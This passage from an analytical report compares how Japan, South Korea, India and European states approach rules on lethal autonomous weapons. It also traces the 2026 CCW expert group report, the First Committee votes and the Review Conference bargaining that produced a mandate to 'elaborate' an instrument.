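Japan has sounded more favourable to new rules than the UK. In November 2017 it called the Franco-German working paper "persuasive and valuable", as Acheson records. In 2023 it voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and praised Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, for preparing it. Japan's delegate called the expert group the most appropriate forum for international rule-making and the draft articles one of the best foundations for its work, whereas Australia had called the articles the best vehicle for progress.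 Japan's wording leaves more room for another text, although Japan has insisted that any rules should come from the CCW.

Japan has declared since 2019 that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and it repeated this in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It defends autonomous weapons with meaningful human involvement, arguing that they could reduce human error and save labour, an attraction for armed forces short of recruits. In June 2025 the defence ministry issued guidelines on AI in the development of military equipment, with closer legal and technical review for high-risk projects.

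A national pledge like this has an advantage over a treaty because no other state can block it. But Japan alone decides what "fully autonomous" means, and a later government can withdraw the pledge.

### South Korea

South Korea's position has more to do with its border. North Korea has a large army just across the demilitarised zone, and machines that watch the border could replace soldiers in exposed posts. In the 2000s a South Korean company developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for this purpose that could detect intruders by itself. Officials said a person had to approve its fire, but outside observers disputed whether it also had an automatic mode. Such a gun is easier to defend legally than most autonomous weapons because few civilians enter the zone, but it could still fire at a defector or a soldier trying to surrender.

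South Korea's treatment of other controversial weapons may indicate what it would accept on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it told the UN First Committee that it had stayed out of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions because of the "unique security situation" on the Korean peninsula. It has adopted its own limits instead. Under a 2008 directive, the armed forces may plan to acquire only cluster munitions that have self-deactivation devices and a failure rate below one per cent. South Korea has also suspended mine exports since 1997 and accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which restricts them but does not ban them.

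South Korea voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but warned against an "arbitrary deadline" and against anything that might undermine the expert group. It also asked states to weigh the benefits of new technology as well as the risks. It put its own diplomatic effort into a series of summits on responsible military AI, which it had started with the Netherlands in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The summits cover everything from logistics to nuclear command, which allows them to reach governments that would not discuss a weapons treaty but makes them a poor place to settle specific questions such as how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets.

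### India

India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which called for binding law in 2017. Cuba and Brazil referred to the Movement's statement when they argued for a treaty in Geneva that November. India, however, considered a treaty premature. Gill of India was chairing the expert group when it agreed on its non-binding principles in 2018. This outcome suited India, but it is not evidence of Indian policy, because a chair acts for the whole group. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by MP-IDSA, a think tank that the Indian defence ministry funds, describes the country as a champion of flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability and humanitarian law.

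India did not sponsor the draft articles, and it voted differently from the other three countries in the General Assembly. The table shows its votes in the First Committee.

| Vote | Whole resolution | Paragraphs to which India objected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Against | Voted against references to human rights law, a Human Rights Council resolution and the risk of an arms race |
| November 2024 | Abstained | Voted against references to human rights and criminal law, and against concepts it considered too broad; abstained on two paragraphs over parallel mandates |
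| November 2025 | In favour | Abstained on the reference to human rights law |

In 2023 the committee approved the resolution by 164 votes to 5. The UK, Japan and South Korea voted in favour, while India voted against it with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. India said that the CCW was the right forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and that parallel processes would duplicate effort. It wanted the expert group to build on its own work, especially on definitions. India did not mention that it also has a veto in the CCW, but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

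Although India relies on existing law, it cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. Its later statements suggest that it objected to the mention of human rights law. India (2024) argued that human rights law and international criminal law were outside the committee's subject. India (2025), a statement on military AI, went further and said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India does not accept human rights obligations there. India therefore uses "existing law" to mean a narrower body of rules than many other governments do. The difference could matter in Kashmir or on a disputed border, where it may be unclear whether an armed conflict exists and human rights law would set stricter limits on lethal force.

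India's move from opposition to support reflects changes in the text at least as much as a change in India's position, and it does not mean that India now wants a treaty. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and again called the CCW the appropriate forum. Stop Killer Robots (2025) described that year's text as a modest approach that supported the expert group's mandate without prejudging its outcome.

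India also accepts some binding arms control. It has not joined the mine ban treaty but is a party to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which it praises for taking account of the defence needs of states with long borders. To comply, it stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find and made its existing ones detectable. The protocol is the closest precedent for what India might eventually accept on autonomous weapons, namely detailed restrictions that it could help write or veto and that would let it keep the weapons.

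## Where these states disagree, and how they acted in the 2026 negotiations

European and middle-power governments agree that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that people must keep some control over the use of force. They disagree about whether that law needs additions, whether the result of the talks must be legally binding, which weapons to prohibit, and whether to stay in a forum where one state can block a decision all the others support.

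### Whether existing law is enough

Russia was the bluntest opponent of new rules at a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. Its delegate said that humanitarian law applied fully, that nobody had given convincing reasons for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate, worried about leaving that choice to each state, warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

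The governments between these two were less direct. The UK wanted the talks to stay grounded in humanitarian law. Japan wanted universal and effective norms, and rules that could command consensus. India warned against impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology, but it also wanted states to tell one another how they apply the agreed principles at home. The Netherlands had told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2025 that states need clear, technology-agnostic measures where the existing framework "does not suffice" (Government of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*). The statement did not specify where the framework falls short.

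The dispute is therefore mainly about who interprets the law. A government that trusts its own lawyers and commanders gains little from common limits on its weapons, but it may still want them for other countries' weapons. India's proposed exchange would let governments see how far their interpretations differ without requiring anyone to change them.

### Whether the result must be binding, and when to decide

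Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Panama wanted the next mandate to name a new protocol as its goal. If the mandate leaves the legal form open, a government can accept strong wording and later insist that it was only advice. A government that fears a treaty may also weaken every sentence in case the text becomes law.

Other supporters of a treaty were more flexible. Norway wanted a binding instrument to be one aim of the negotiations, with room for guidelines, and Switzerland was open to combining legal and political commitments. Singapore doubted that a treaty would be effective without the states that develop and operate these weapons, and thought a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" many hoped for.

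Press accounts conflict on what France and Germany wanted. According to Bot Mutiny, both asked for binding rules in October 2026, but Stanciuc reports that a month later France wanted only a hybrid document and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

Their own statements suggest a position in between. In September 2025 both joined 40 other states in declaring that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument", without specifying its legal form (Brazil, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). On the first day of the September 2026 meeting, France asked for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026, transcript of that day). The next day it said the mandate could be to negotiate, but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. Germany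 spoke of "a meaningful instrument" and did not mention negotiations or legal form.

Both governments were thus willing to negotiate a text before deciding whether it would be legally binding. In these statements, neither insisted on a treaty or asked for a purely voluntary result. The evidence is weaker for Germany, whose clearest commitment to negotiations dates from 2025.

Six of the seven states behind the 2022 two-tier paper signed the 2025 declaration. The Netherlands did not, probably because it was chairing the expert group and had to mediate. The UK, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign either. Richard Moyes, who writes for the British advocacy group Article 36, criticised the UK's absence in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025). He pointed out that 14 NATO members had joined and that the UK had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.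 The criticism is fair, although a government can prefer a forum because it expects the talks there to move slowly.

### Which systems to prohibit

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition like the radar-hunting aircraft described earlier. The commander confines it to 25 square kilometres of farmland for 40 minutes. The munition looks for armoured vehicles by their shape and heat, and attacks the first close match. An operator watches over a video link and can abort the attack but does not have to approve it.

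| Approach | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Is it prohibited? |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2021 | Partially, because the commander has set the mission | No, but national controls apply |
| UK, 2017 | No, because it does not understand its commander's intent | No |
| UK, since 2022 | No fixed definition | No general answer; the required human involvement depends on the context |
| Draft articles, 2023, co-sponsored by the UK | Yes | No, if people can anticipate and control its effects |
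| Two-tier treaty with the ICRC's prohibitions | Yes | No, if it is predictable and does not target people; binding limits apply |
| General ban | Yes | Yes |

Except under a general ban, the army could probably use the munition on this mission. The differences become clearer if the mission changes.

If the enemy jams the video link, the operator can no longer abort. France would still consider the munition only partially autonomous, because it keeps to its assigned area and targets. The British ministry would ask whether the earlier human decisions were enough in the circumstances, and it might accept them over empty farmland but not near a town. A treaty that mandated timely deactivation could require that the munition break off when it loses the link. An army that expects heavy jamming would resist that rule, because the enemy could then easily defend itself by jamming.

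If the software could extend the search to a neighbouring valley, or add supply trucks to its targets, without anyone's approval, France would call the munition fully autonomous and prohibit it. The munition would not meet the UK's 2017 threshold if it was only following a rule and did not understand its commander's aims. The draft articles would prohibit it only if its design or effects broke their other conditions. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable systems, and it would have good grounds to include this one if the crew could not foresee which targets the software would add.

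A third version of the munition searches for pickup trucks that carry armed men. Farmers drive the same trucks, and some carry rifles, so existing law would already prohibit the attack in many places. The ICRC also wants to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people, and supporters of that ban would have to decide whether it covers a strike on a truck because of its passengers. France's distinction between full and partial autonomy would not help here, because the munition would be operating exactly as instructed.

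States had trouble agreeing even on what to discuss. SIPRI records that in 2025 they debated a "working characterization" of the weapons at length and disagreed on several key points. The characterization determines only which weapons the rules cover. As the munition shows, governments can agree that a weapon is autonomous and still disagree about whether to ban it.

### Whether to stay in a forum ruled by consensus

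In September 2026, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea and India defended the CCW as the forum for the talks, mainly because of its membership. Japan stressed that the 128 parties included the major players, and South Korea and India warned that parallel efforts would fragment the rules. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere.

The consensus rule also had critics inside the convention. Panama complained that states were using it as a veto, and Sri Lanka said that consensus should not become an obstacle to progress. Palestine wanted a special conference under Article 8 of the CCW if the Review Conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, and Panama thought this option was worth exploring.

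Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, and supporters of negotiations might have that majority. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, found 76 states in favour of negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The total was 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 states joined in March 2026, when the African Group supported negotiations, and four more joined in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called this the strongest momentum yet for a treaty in the CCW. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a determined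 opponent could probably still block the text.

The remaining option is a treaty outside the CCW. SIPRI (2025) still regarded the convention as the leading forum, but advised states to build on the rolling text wherever they negotiated. In November 2026, the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

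By then the consensus rule was also holding up routine business. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had demanded that observers, above all the European Union, speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted any party to be able to stop the observers' session if an observer broke these conditions. Germany and other EU members objected that this would undermine the president's powers. The UK said the late slot implied that observers had nothing to add.

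The case for the CCW is strongest if the major powers are prepared to accept some restraint there. If they are not, the other parties can talk to them but have no prospect of binding them. A treaty outside the CCW could at least settle the rules among its members and might influence what others consider acceptable. Japan and South Korea have particular reason to hesitate over such a treaty, since they could be bound by limits that China and North Korea had not accepted.

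### The September elements

The expert group adopted its report early on 5 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. States agreed in the report on a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons for the first time, and affirmed that people need to exercise control and judgment to comply with the law. The report also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and a section on responsibility. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement, calling it positive news from Geneva, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

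Several delegations regretted what the group had removed from the text. Brazil cited the references to reliability, predictability and traceability (being able to reconstruct how a weapon reached its result), and Ireland cited legal reviews for modified systems. Brazil also said the text no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold names the United States and Russia as the states that pushed to weaken the text.

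This outcome is a problem for the view that states should clarify existing law before writing new law. The United States and the UK had co-sponsored the detailed draft articles of 2023, but the ICRC found that the 2026 report mostly restated general principles and gave developers and users too little specific guidance. The US delegate said the group needed more time to explain how the law applies and when to review modified weapons. That may be true, but the group had already had three years, and according to Løvold, American diplomats had helped shorten the text.

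France gave up a requirement more central to its position, that a person approve any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Norway pointed out that the report omits this requirement, which the French definition uses to separate full from partial autonomy. France named limits on such changes as a subject for further work, but still welcomed the report as confirming the approach that combines prohibitions and regulations.

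India also thought the elements were built around the two tiers, and called them a "strong and carefully balanced foundation", but Cuba complained that the twofold approach had not been kept. The report still has prohibitions and regulations, but Brazil considered the language on prohibitions diluted, which helps explain how India and Cuba could both be right. India gave up little by approving the elements, because they are not binding.

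The four governments that rely most on existing law avoided asking for negotiations. India wanted enough time to "continue deliberations", and Japan and South Korea spoke of further discussions. The UK wanted a new mandate that built on the results and preserved the consensus. Even so, South Korea, Russia and the United States were the only countries that had spoken ten times or more by the last morning of the expert group's final session, according to Automated Decision Research. The Netherlands spoke mainly through its ambassador in the chair, so its record that month is better evidence of its skill as a broker than of how hard it would press for two-tier rules.

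### Belgium and the October proposals

Belgium still backed the Franco-German declaration in the spring of 2018. That July its parliament adopted a resolution that called for an international ban on killer robots and asked that Belgian forces never use them. By September 2025 Belgium had joined the declaration in favour of negotiations. Reaching Critical Will lists Belgium as endorsing that declaration again when it was submitted as a working paper later that year. The parliamentary resolution gave Belgium a reason to go further than its diplomats had, but the long delay suggests that the progress of the rolling text and the growing number of like-minded states also mattered.

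At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Belgium presented a paper with France, Germany and Singapore on possible next steps within the CCW. Belgium stressed that the paper did not advocate any of the options, one of which was to continue the existing talks. By mid-October, Belgium had proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year, together with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. France, Germany and Singapore did not join the proposal. Løvold reports that the expert group would have met for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven states did not list any prohibitions but wanted negotiators to build on the September elements.

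On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, circulated a slower version that kept the goal of a protocol but gave reluctant governments another year. It provided for 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Belgium had meanwhile warned the First Committee that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would seriously damage confidence in the CCW, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

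On 29 October the First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, so France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK, Japan, South Korea and India either supported it or abstained. The resolution could not bind the CCW, and voting for it did not commit a government to a treaty. A government could therefore support it in New York and resist a protocol in Geneva three weeks later without contradicting itself.

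### The Review Conference

Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Delegates continued informally to get around the veto, and Russia kept out observers, including the EU. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc also counted the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that resisted.

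Løvold gives the fullest account of the closed-door bargaining, in which Schialer's proposal lost its main terms one after another:

- **Thursday evening.** The operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Alternatives had appeared for "negotiate" and "protocol", and another sentence reduced the purpose largely to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
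- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- **Friday night.** Supporters of a treaty accepted first an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified the legal form.
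- **By 3:30.** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The French idea of a hybrid document came close to the wording on the table on Friday night, and the German preference for an instrument matched the later drafts. By two in the morning the other governments had left the legal form open, but Russia reportedly still objected to negotiating at all and to any mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. This is strong evidence that postponing the question of legal form is not enough to win over the opponents.

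Belgium also softened its position in the final hours, along with Austria, Brazil and Ireland, because these states feared ending the talks with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. A month earlier, Belgium had warned that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would damage the CCW, but it accepted a result without one. The concession kept the subject on the CCW's agenda and avoided an immediate decision on whether to leave that forum.

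Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding agreement, as ABC News reports. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

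A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted one in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the General Assembly can vote. The November mandate requires consensus on an instrument of unspecified status, so a government that dislikes its content or legal form can block it again in 2028.
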